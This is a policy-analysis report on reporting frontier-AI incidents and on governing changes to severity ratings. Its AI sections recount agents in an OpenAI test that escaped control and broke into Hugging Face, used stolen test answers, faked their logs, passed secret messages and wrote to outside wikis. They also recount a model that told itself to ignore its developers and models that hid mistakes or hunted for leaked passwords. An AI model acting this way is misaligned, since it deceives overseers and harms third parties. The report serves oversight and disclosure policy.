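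Still, the incentive to avoid a report is probably weaker than the incentive to avoid a Critical danger level, which stops development. According to Arnold and Llerena, existing laws require reports to include little more than the date of the incident and a brief summary. Writing one therefore takes little effort, but a company may fear what could follow, such as an investigation, a lawsuit or a subpoena.

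### The July break-in as a test

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it could only qualify as the fourth kind of incident. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold".

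KQED had also concluded that the law did not apply, partly because it "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena found it unclear whether the law applied. Their reading is closer to the statute on the exclusion, which covers only an evaluation designed to produce the deceptive behaviour, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

| Condition | For a duty to report | Against |
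|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every available means of solving the task |
| This happened outside a test designed to produce it | The test measured hacking on set tasks, not deception or attacks on real companies | The agents were taking a test at the time |
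| It showed materially increased catastrophic risk | The models attacked a real company without instructions | The financial harm was limited, and most improvements in ability also raise the possible harm |

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. These findings make the first condition much easier to meet. METR's report also came after the hearing at which Snow gave the state's view. A developer may have only days to decide whether to report an incident, while the evidence can take weeks to collect, so the developer should review the decision when an investigation ends.

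The third condition remains the hardest to meet. If OpenAI had decided that the break-in showed Critical ability, its highest danger level, it would have had trouble denying that the incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The lower level therefore also helped the argument that OpenAI had nothing to report. No published evidence shows that OpenAI took this into account.

The state's official agreed that the incident fell below the threshold, so the case is better evidence of a high threshold than of OpenAI abusing its discretion. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean the law to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said, "It’s unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

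OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI policy research organisation GovAI. It also published an account on July 21, which gave the public more information than a confidential summary to California would have. But Hugging Face had announced the attack five days earlier, so OpenAI could not have kept the whole incident secret for long.

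An incident that outsiders have not noticed is a better test of a company's willingness to disclose. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant wiki for German software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web replied that OpenAI had signed the European code, but conceded that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories.

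### The amendment OpenAI proposed

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

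This wording would almost certainly have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. It would also be easier to apply than the current fourth category, because nobody would have to judge whether deception or catastrophic risk was involved. The victim can often tell whether someone got past its security and reached private data, so the developer would not be the only one with the facts.

The definition also excludes an attack confined to the developer's own computers, however serious, because it involves no third party. It probably excludes posts on an open wiki too, since anybody can write there without getting past security or seeing confidential information.

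OpenAI opposed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and supported SB 53 only after he signed it. Its request is some evidence that a developer will accept a lower reporting threshold. However, the break-in was already public, and a company that has just had an embarrassing incident gives up little by asking that its competitors report similar ones. Nathan Calvin of Encode mocked the company's account of its history with the law but welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers.

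### Three tracks for disclosure

On September 16 OpenAI introduced a voluntary procedure for cases that no law requires it to report. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe three tracks:

| Track | Time to public disclosure |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
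| Minor investigation | Twelve business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases that involve third parties | Longer, with no number of days given |

If the count starts when a case is assigned to a track, a case assigned on a Monday would be public by Tuesday of the following week on the first track, or by Wednesday of the week after that on the second. The slower track gives the company eight more calendar days. That could be enough time to launch a product or sign a contract before the case becomes public, but the delay will seldom benefit the company much beyond that.

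The third track is more useful to a company that wants to delay bad news, because it has no fixed deadline. It also covers cases in which a model has affected somebody outside OpenAI, which the public often has the most reason to hear about. There are good reasons for the extra time. The victim may need to repair a flaw before attackers read about it, and OpenAI says that security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. OpenAI may publish a short notice first.

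Under OpenAI's procedure, someone who wanted more time could argue that a case is more complicated, whereas the retailer's manager gains time by arguing that a finding is less serious. A reviewer who looked only for lowered ratings would miss a delay gained by claiming complexity. The extra investigation would look like diligence, and might well be.

OpenAI's own staff choose the track. Employees who think the company should disclose an incident but are overruled can escalate the matter to senior leadership. This right helps to balance the procedure, because it belongs to people who want more disclosure, whereas merchants in the payment card scheme appeal only against ratings that are too harsh. But senior leaders also have the most to lose from bad publicity, and an employee has to know about a case to object. The procedure gives the last word to nobody outside the company. (SB 53 separately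 protects whistleblowers.)

The first six disclosures included cases of models hiding their mistakes, looking for leaked passwords to online services and using an internal software store as a message board. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026) describes all six as behaviour the company observed in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October. If both are right, OpenAI took at least four and a half months to notice that incident. A deadline of six business days does little to speed up disclosure if the count starts only after someone notices the incident.

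The company says its procedure favours transparency even when the importance of an incident is uncertain. It does not seem to have been required to publish any of the six. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because there was no "industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards". Outsiders cannot judge how the company uses its discretion because they don't see the cases its teams reviewed but did not publish.

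### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. No court has yet tested the allegations in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

Its introduction focuses on OpenAI's safety claims and does not accuse the company of giving a model too low a danger level. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that in the weeks before the break-in it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told the company.

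The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI was testing models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. This kind of argument gives developers another reason to prefer lower ratings. A document that rates a model as highly dangerous could help a plaintiff show that the company knew of the risk, as a disclosed control weakness can. A developer that never rated the danger might look negligent, but a plaintiff would have less written evidence to use against it.

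OpenAI had given a different account in September. Chen said models' abilities had grown faster than the company expected, but that there were also "things internally that we can change and improve". OpenAI admitted that its controls had been inadequate, but not that it should have foreseen the attack. KQED reported that OpenAI had also said in July it was in contact with law enforcement and other authorities about the incident.

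According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". But Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state's press release gives the number as "at least 80". The complaint also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of.

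These 80 incidents and the ones OpenAI has published may not cover the same thing, so subtracting one count from the other would not reliably show how many were concealed. The 80 are losses of control during testing. OpenAI's published cases are examples of misalignment, a category that also includes a model that invents missing data without escaping from anything. The complaint's introduction also does not define where one loss of control ends and the next begins, so the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined, could count as one loss of control or many.

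In Fried and Sabin's report, 27 is the number of summaries into which one unreleased model had inserted instructions to itself, such as to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI disclosed all 27 as a single incident. To compare what OpenAI knew with what it disclosed, an investigator would need one list of incidents showing when staff discovered each one, how they graded it and whom they told. California says it has asked for this detail and has not received it.

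### AI incidents in company filings

Companies listed on a US stock exchange must tell investors about material events, which could bring AI incidents to light even where no AI law applies. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested how often this happens. They took the 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports, and could match 307 of them to 21 listed US companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the following 12 months.

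| Closest match in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A resulting lawsuit or investigation, but not the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely related to the incident, and it matched both the technology and the type of harm in just 84 of the 278 cases. An investor could therefore read that a company's automated systems might cause harm without learning that one of them already had.

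The low numbers are fairly robust. A second person graded 68 of the incidents and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them, but disagreed on all three in the lawsuit category. The researchers later decided that one of those three did identify the incident, which would raise the 4 to 5. They also read every relevant filing for 40 incidents in the bottom two rows and found no missed disclosures. Because that sample is small, the true share of missed disclosures could still be as high as about 7%. In that case they would have missed around 20 disclosures, compared with the seven they found, but the great majority of incidents would still be absent from the filings.

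None of this shows that a company broke the law or played down an incident. An incident can badly hurt someone without being material to investors, and materiality depends on the size of the company. Zillow disclosed about $304 million in charges from winding down its algorithm-assisted home-buying business. For a company with a yearly profit of $100 billion, the same charges would be 0.3% of profit. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, so in most cases a fair-minded accountant could easily have called the cost immaterial.

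In other cases the company had only hosted someone else's system, or newspapers had already covered the event. To find a downgrade, researchers would need to know how staff graded the incident internally, which public filings do not show.

Companies disclosed the incident or a legal consequence in 2 of 42 severe cases and 4 of 215 limited ones. These numbers are too small to settle whether companies disclose a larger share of severe incidents, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting even a threefold difference. The sample also starts with incidents that reached the press and leaves out those involving only private companies, so it does not cover failures that a developer noticed in its own laboratory and told nobody about.

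### Near misses, outside investigators and safe harbour

GovAI's brief recommends that governments require developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. In a near miss, a model might escape its test environment but fail to get into another company's systems. Developers can learn as much from this as from a successful attack, because the same control failed in both. If near misses had to be reported, developers could also no longer avoid a report by arguing that the harm was small.

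The brief also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. OpenAI let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine the break-in, but limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. They still found the faked logs, so even a restricted investigation was valuable. But a company that invites its investigators can keep them away from the questions most likely to embarrass it. GovAI also wants governments to specify which data developers must preserve. Without such a requirement, investigators who arrive late may have little to examine.

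Its safe harbour proposal addresses the incentive to stay silent by having governments try out arrangements that protect developers who report early and candidly from some of the consequences. In an invented example, a report would cost a company $2 million in legal trouble, while silence carries a 10% chance of a $10 million penalty. The expected cost of silence is $1 million, so silence is cheaper. If a safe harbour cut the cost of reporting to $500,000, reporting would be cheaper. But a careless developer could use a prompt report to escape responsibility for harm it should have prevented, so the protection would have to exclude negligence and victims' claims.

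Arnold and Llerena point out that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and no rule sets a minimum standard for the assessment, a company can avoid the duty by assessing less. They suggest minimum requirements for assessments. They would also let companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that no company suffers for assessing risks thoroughly.

There is a good case against a very low threshold. Suppose the law counted every blocked attempt to get around a control, and models made one such attempt in every 100,000 tasks. A developer whose models carried out a billion tasks a month would have to file 10,000 reports a month. An official who could read 20 a day would get through about 420 a month, so the office would need about 24 people for that developer alone, and an important report could easily go unread. The developer's staff would have less time to fix problems,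 and might record trivial events "just in case", as some English police forces did under pressure from inspectors.

A low reporting threshold can also put developers with good monitoring at a disadvantage. A developer that checks everything its models do will find more near misses than one that checks a tenth of it, and may look ten times as dangerous in the public figures.

Arnold and Llerena would keep the reporting threshold low but make most reports easy to file. Developers would report routine incidents in periodic batches, while a small number of severe incidents would need a rapid report and a fuller account later. This still leaves a threshold between routine and severe, and developers would have a reason to call a severe incident routine. But a regulator would at least have both kinds on file and could regrade a sample of the routine ones.

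## Separation of duties and review of changed ratings

A regulator that regrades a sample of incidents can find wrong ratings only after they have been assigned. An organisation can make wrong ratings harder to assign by deciding who may change a rating, what they must record and who checks the changes. The main principle is separation of duties, which means that whoever benefits from a decision may not make and approve it alone.

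US federal agencies take their version of the rule from control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards that NIST updated in August 2025. AC-5, which STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* reproduces, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties it wants to keep apart, then set access permissions to match. The aim is to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion", so one person should not be able to make a dishonest change alone, though two people working together still could.

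AC-5 concerns access to computer systems. Applying it to severity ratings extends it only slightly, because a rating is usually a field in a database that some accounts can edit.

### One finding and six jobs

Suppose a tester finds a flaw in the retailer's checkout server that scores 7.5, so the checkout team has 30 days to repair it. Six jobs affect what happens to the rating.

| Job | Who could do it | Who should not do it alone |
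|---|---|---|
| Report the finding | The tester | The checkout team |
| Set the first rating | A security analyst with written criteria | Anyone whose deadline depends on it |
| Request a change | The checkout team or the tester | Open to both sides |
| Approve the change | A risk manager outside the checkout team's chain of command | Whoever requested it |
| Set the bands and deadlines and run the dashboard | The compliance office | Anyone whose results appear on it |
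| Keep the log of changes | Internal audit | Anyone who can edit ratings or grant permission to edit them |

The last row follows an example in AC-5, which keeps staff who administer access away from audit functions. The compliance office runs the dashboard because a manager who cannot edit a rating could get the same green status by changing a band or a deadline. The checkout team knows its server best, so it should be able to request a lower rating and supply the evidence. A company with five engineers cannot give every job to a different person. It could let the tester also set the first rating, since a lower rating would not relieve a person in either job of a deadline, but different people should request and approve a lower rating.

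Security products differ in how far they support separation of duties. In AppScan, a tool for testing applications, users can override a severity by hand unless an administrator has restricted their user type, according to HCL Software's *Changing the severity of an issue by modifying its CVSS score*. The restriction also covers the answers used to calculate the CVSS score, which is sensible because a user could otherwise lower the score by changing an answer. Users with access can also accidentally change a high finding to "Undetermined" by telling AppScan to calculate the severity while the CVSS answers are blank. A dashboard that counts only high findings would then miss it.

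Nucleus' *Finding severities*, the manual for a product that collects findings from many scanners, describes nearly the opposite arrangement. Teams that receive findings to repair can adjust the severity themselves, and the manual presents this as an advantage because one team's changes do not affect another's priorities. This is harmless if the severity only orders a team's own to-do list, but if it also sets a deadline, the team can give itself more time by lowering the severity. A company could avoid the problem by giving teams a separate priority field to edit.

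### When the safety team works for the product head

Suppose a safety analyst at an AI developer rates a failed test as high severity two weeks before a launch. The product head, whose bonus depends on the launch, asks to change the rating to medium. The analyst has to approve the change, but the product head sets the analyst's pay and decides who gets promoted. The duties are therefore not really separated, even though two people are involved.

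The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which covers banks' statistical models, offers a more demanding test. It uses the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by people with enough expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about a change. The analyst may have the expertise, but their independence is doubtful because refusing the request could damage their career. They also lack standing if the product head can launch anyway.

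The guidance excludes generative AI, so applying the test to an AI developer's safety team is an analogy. The guidance also states that the quality of a review depends more on its rigour and effectiveness than on organisational structure. A stubborn reviewer in the product team may therefore be more useful than a timid one in a separate department.

Reviewers who are separate from the team that runs a system can also know less about it and easily misjudge it. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), part of the new rules for cloud services that sell to the US government, strongly discourages providers from having a separate compliance branch run its own process for handling vulnerabilities, unless the branch takes its data directly from the teams that maintain the service.

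The product team can keep explaining the system while somebody who does not report to the product head decides the rating. If the company wants the product head to be able to launch over an objection, it can require a signed decision to accept the risk and leave the rating at high. The chief executive still has authority over both people, so for the most serious grades, the only approver free of that authority may be a board committee or an independent outside rater.

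### Safeguards on a changed rating

FedRAMP's older procedure for lowering a rating, the deviation request, has several safeguards. A provider that thinks a finding should have a lower rating sends a request to the authorizing official, who decides for the government whether a service is safe enough to use. FedRAMP (2021) sets out a spreadsheet with separate columns for the original rating, the adjusted rating, the request's status and the reasons. Only an approved adjustment may change the repair date, and the provider may never change the detection date. If a scanner raises a rating, the provider can record the increase without a request.

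Keeping the original rating beside the new one preserves the original, but this is of little use if the owner chose both. FedRAMP (2025) therefore requires providers to start from the CVSS base score in the National Vulnerability Database where one exists. That score is now less independent because NIST no longer routinely adds its own to flaws that already have a score. Readers can also miss the comparison if the two ratings appear together only in a spreadsheet and the monthly summary counts the new one.

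A written reason gives a later reviewer something to test. Someone can check "the firewall blocks this port from every outside address" in a few minutes, but "low risk in our environment" could justify almost any downgrade. People soon learn which wording gets approved and paste it into every request. Aikido, another security product, requires a reason when a user raises or lowers the severity of a whole group of findings (*Manually Adjust Issue Severity*).

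Requiring approval from outside the owning team prevents the simplest abuse, in which a manager lowers a rating without telling anyone. In the older FedRAMP procedure, the approver works for the customer agency, whose data is at risk. But many agencies may use the same service, and they must agree on how to decide. Some groups give every agency a set period to comment (FedRAMP recommends two weeks) and treat silence as approval, so an agency that is too busy to read the request counts as having approved it. Other groups appoint voting members, and FedRAMP recommends at least two.

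An organisation can also approve a rule in advance instead of approving each change. GitLab's *5 ways to fix misleading vulnerability severities with policy* (2026) describes policies that automatically raise, lower or set the severity of every finding that matches certain conditions, such as known flaws in an internal directory. The product logs each automatic change in the finding's history and in the audit events. Developers cannot edit the policies, but authorised users can override them by hand for individual findings. One policy can change up to 1,000 existing findings in a run, and a single pattern can match every CVE from 2023. Approving a policy can therefore mean approving hundreds of downgrades that nobody has reviewed individually.

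Expiry dates limit how long a downgrade can outlast its reason. For example, a firewall may justify a medium rating in March, but an engineer may remove it in June. ServiceNow's product ends such reductions on a set date, as described earlier, and FedRAMP's older procedure requires providers to reassess periodically any weaknesses they cannot fix without breaking the service. Expiry achieves little if staff renew every reduction with one click. The firewall may also be removed before the expiry date, so it helps to link the reduction to the safeguard and reopen the finding when somebody changes the safeguard. Aikido's product does not apply a group's adjusted severity to new findings in that group, so someone has to consider each new one.

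Stricter approval for changes that cross a threshold focuses review on the changes that owners have an incentive to make. An owner could still lower a score from 8.9 to 7.1 with light approval, then from 7.1 to 6.9 the next quarter, when the change looks like a rounding correction. Reviewers can prevent this by comparing every new score with the original rather than the previous one.

Someone who reports a finding should also be able to appeal against a downgrade. In the earlier example of one-sided appeals, 15 findings kept ratings that were too low because their owners had no reason to complain. If the people who reported them successfully appealed against a third of those ratings, 10 errors would remain. For this to work, the company has to tell reporters when a rating changes. Even then, few will appeal against their own manager. OpenAI similarly lets staff who lose an argument about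 disclosure take it to senior leaders, but they too may be reluctant to challenge their managers.

Aikido goes further with penetration tests, in which testers attack a system with the owner's permission. "For compliance reasons", customers cannot edit the severity of these findings and have to discuss any disagreement with Aikido. The ban protects a report that an auditor or the tested company's own customers may rely on. It also makes honest corrections depend on Aikido, which made the original judgement.

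### FedRAMP's move from approval to disclosure

Cloud providers are now moving away from deviation requests. New rules become mandatory on December 7, 2026. Providers that miss this deadline can keep their certification under a corrective action plan until March 7, 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), a provider estimates how badly a flaw could affect government customers and rates it from N0 (extremely unlikely to have any adverse effect) to N5 (a debilitating effect on more than one agency). The rules include no step for an agency to approve a lower estimate.

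Providers must report to agencies at least monthly instead of seeking approval. The reports must give each finding's past and current ratings and the time of each completed reduction. Providers must also explain findings that are overdue or likely to become so, and findings they have accepted, meaning they do not intend to fix them fully or will not do so within 192 days. The reports need not include a reason for a lowered estimate.

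The rating and two other judgements that the provider makes affect how quickly it should act. The table gives the recommended time limits for services in Class C, the second-highest of FedRAMP's four classes of assurance.

| Rating | Likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| N4 | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
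| N3 | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| N2 | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

Lowering a reachable, exploitable finding from N4 to N3 gains 12 days, while leaving it at N4 but deciding that attackers are not likely to exploit it gains 60. A company that wants stricter approval for important changes would therefore do better to base that requirement on days gained than on the number of grades changed.

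The time limits start when the provider finishes its evaluation, so a slow evaluation also delays the deadline. Class C providers should evaluate findings within five days, and they must report both the detection time and the evaluation time so that an agency can see the delay between them.

FedRAMP recommends that agencies generally limit their reviews to overdue and accepted vulnerabilities rated above N2. A provider that lowers a finding from N3 to N2 therefore also removes it from most agencies' reviews. The required report gives only the current rating of each accepted vulnerability, so an agency would have to look through earlier monthly reports to find out whether the provider had lowered the rating before accepting it.

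The new rules offer some protection against convenient answers. If a provider does not know how a flaw would affect customers, FedRAMP (2026) tells it to assume a debilitating effect until it can prove otherwise. FedRAMP also warns that providers who recklessly or deliberately dismiss flaws as unlikely to be exploitable will put their certification at risk. This penalty depends on someone noticing the dismissal, most probably after an attack.

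There is a good practical case for the change, because a two-week comment period makes no sense for a finding that a provider should deal with in four days. But the change also lets a provider gain time from a doubtful downgrade before an official has agreed to it, which the old procedure did not allow.

### Overrides of bank models

Banks have a similar problem when a loan officer approves an applicant whom a scoring model rejected. This is an override, in which a person replaces a rating set by a tool, a model or an earlier rater. An officer with a sales target has a reason to override too often.

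The US bank regulators' current guidance, issued in April 2026, does not mention overrides. It says that documentation can help banks track exceptions, and that banks should document, justify and evaluate the adjustments they make when customising a supplier's model. This gives general support for keeping a log of overrides, but the guidance does not list what to record. The guidance is not enforceable, although supervisors can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the same reform withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

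Banks have an advantage over security teams because loans eventually go bad or get repaid. The guidance recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes, and a bank can do the same for overrides. If loans that officers approved against the model's recommendation default at a rate of 8%, and similar loans just above the model's cut-off default at 4%, the officers' judgement is making things worse. A security team that downgraded 100 flaws might see attackers use one of them in a year, or none, and would learn very little from either result, so it needs a second opinion on the ratings themselves.

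### How many changes to check

An independent rater can get that second opinion cheaply by grading a random sample of downgrades again. If a share p of all downgrades is wrong, and the rater checks n of them and recognises every error, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 10% of downgrades wrong and a sample of 30, this is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If the rater checks 60 and finds no errors, the true rate is probably below about 5%, because a rate of 5% would produce a clean sample of 60 less than one time in twenty. (This is what statisticians mean by 95% confidence.)

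A sample of 30 works well for showing that a problem exists, but it gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Three errors out of 30 suggest a rate of 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 27%.

Raters also miss some wrong downgrades. If they recognise only half of them, the chance of finding at least one in 30 falls from 96% to about 79%, and finding none in a sample of 60 shows only that the true rate is below about 10%. Raters will also disagree with some defensible ratings. If about one rating in four changes on a second look, as it may have for the CVSS users described earlier, a rater would disagree with seven or eight of 30 honest downgrades.

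The rater should be given a mix of downgraded findings and findings that nobody changed, without knowing which are which or what the current ratings are. Suppose the rater thinks 12 of 30 downgraded findings deserve a higher rating, but only 4 of 30 unchanged ones. Ordinary disagreement should affect both groups, so the difference suggests a problem with the downgrades. Including unchanged findings also reveals ratings that were too low from the start, which owners had no reason to dispute.

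Which downgrades are sampled can matter more than how many. Suppose 40 of last year's 200 downgrades moved a finding past a threshold, and five of those 40 were wrong. A random sample of 30 would include at least one of the five about 56% of the time if drawn from all 200, and almost certainly if drawn from the 40.

Automatic rating changes should be reviewed separately from manual ones. If a log has 600 entries and one policy produced 570 of them, a random sample of 30 will contain about 28 copies of the same decision. The rater should examine the policy once, check whether it fits a few of the findings it changed, and draw the sample from the manual changes.

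Checking a sample of downgrades can also deter unjustified ones. In the earlier example of a $3,000 repair, the chance of detection had to reach 29% before a downgrade stopped saving the owner money. Raters who checked a third of all downgrades and recognised nine in ten of the unjustified ones they checked would detect 30% of unjustified downgrades. Owners should know the odds of a check but not which findings the rater will pick, just as auditors in the Gujarat experiment knew the odds but not which of their work would be checked.

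### Warning signs in the log

Reviewers can also use a log of rating changes to decide where to look. The simplest check is to compare the number of downgrades with the number of upgrades, but a large excess of downgrades may only mean that the scanner tends to rate findings too severely. The counts also depend on the original ratings, because critical findings can't be upgraded and low ones can't be downgraded. A team with many critical findings will therefore have more downgrades even if it rates them honestly.

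A fairer comparison uses findings that start at the same grade but differ in whether a deadline applies. If a team lowers 30% of the findings rated high on systems covered by the payment card standard and 10% on systems with no deadline, the deadline may be influencing the ratings. Alternatively, staff may examine findings with deadlines more carefully and so catch more of the scanner's mistakes. In that case, they should also find more ratings that are too low.

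Reviewers can check whether changed scores cluster just below a threshold, at values such as 6.8 and 6.9. Because the CVSS formula produces some scores more often than others, they can compare the results with the original scores of the same findings. The software can also cause clustering if it places honest reductions at the top of the medium band, as in ServiceNow's example. Datadog's midpoint scores would hide attempts to lower a rating just enough to cross the threshold, so for Datadog users, counting the findings that change band would be more informative.

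Timing may be the most useful sign that a team is downgrading findings to avoid a deadline. If a team makes 60 downgrades under a 30-day deadline and they are spread evenly, about 10 should fall in the last five days. Thirty in those five days would be suspicious, especially since many findings are already closed by then. But people often leave analysis until a reminder arrives, and a committee that meets monthly will approve a whole month's changes on one day. Reviewers can date each change by when it was requested rather than approved, then regrade some late downgrades and some early ones. If the late ones are wrong no more often than the early ones, the cause is probably poor organisation.

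All these comparisons require a record of the findings whose ratings nobody changed. FedRAMP's 2021 guide required scanner findings in the register only when they were overdue or the provider wanted a deviation. An agency with only the register could therefore count the downgrades but not calculate their share of all findings.

### What review costs

A company has to decide whether the repair deadline keeps running while a request to change a rating is under review. If the deadline is paused, an owner can gain two weeks by filing a request that has no chance of approval. If it keeps running, an owner with a good case may have to start an unnecessary repair because the reviewer is on holiday. FedRAMP's older procedure left the repair date in place until a request was approved, so nobody had a reason to file one just to gain time. A company that does the same should answer requests quickly.

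Reviewers who see mostly sensible requests to downgrade findings come to approve them by habit. If 10 out of every 100 requests are wrong and the reviewer rejects only one request, at least nine bad downgrades get through, each with a signature that makes it look safer. A second approver may not help much if each relies on the other to read the evidence. An organisation can measure the problem by occasionally inserting requests it knows are wrong. A reviewer who approves seven out of ten of these is catching 30% of the bad ones.

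The opposite failure occurs when reviewers are blamed for missed dangers but never for wasted repairs, which gives them a strong incentive to refuse downgrades. If 70 of 100 requests are justified, the reviewer refuses them all, and each repair takes three engineer-days, the company spends 210 engineer-days on flaws that were less urgent than their ratings. Teams may also stop trusting high ratings. The remedy is to count both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, using the same blind sample.

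Strict review can also discourage people from recording findings at all. If a high rating leads to a form, a meeting and an argument, a tester may mention the flaw informally to an engineer instead, and the log will make the system look safer than it is. Reviewers who see only changed ratings cannot detect this, just as inspectors who looked only at how English police forces had classified crimes would have missed the unrecorded ones. Reviewers need another source of findings, such as a scan run by outsiders or a few flaws the company plants deliberately.

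Providers can also configure scanners to miss findings. FedRAMP's 2025 playbook for the older process requires evidence that providers have not altered the scanner settings that an assessor checked. An agency official must approve any changes beyond normal updates. Under the new rules, providers must treat a failure in their detection process as a vulnerability.

### Showing original and adjusted results together

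An organisation can also make downgrading less rewarding by reporting compliance under both the original and the changed ratings. A dashboard that shows both ratings can distinguish eight repairs from eight downgrades, which the retailer's usual dashboard of open findings could not do.

| | On time, original ratings | On time, current ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 70% | 70% |
| After eight repairs | 87.5% | 87.5% |
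| After eight downgrades | 70% | 87.5% |

A director who sees a gap between the columns can ask what caused it. There may be a good reason, since many downgrades are correct. If the company based its target only on the original ratings, honest corrections would not count towards it, and teams would hurry to repair flaws on isolated test machines. If it keeps the target on the adjusted ratings and displays the gap, managers still have some reason to downgrade, but they can no longer expect downgrades to be mistaken for repairs.

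If the dashboard shows the first rating, managers may also try to influence that rating. This is difficult when the rating comes from a public database, but easy when the product head can call a tester who is still writing the report. Testers rate most failed tests of AI models, so the developer would need to save the tester's rating before the product team sees it.

Some of the pressure to downgrade comes from rules that offer no honest alternative. Under FedRAMP's older process, a provider that could not fix a high-risk flaw had to justify a lower rating, because it was not allowed to keep the flaw open as high-risk, according to *Managing Your Vulnerabilities, FedRAMP Style*, a guide from the security assessment firm Coalfire. The new rules let the provider keep the rating, mark the flaw as accepted and explain why. Providers could use this to avoid difficult repairs, but an agency that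 reads "N4, accepted" can decide to stop using the service. It is much less likely to do so if the provider has argued the same flaw down to N2.
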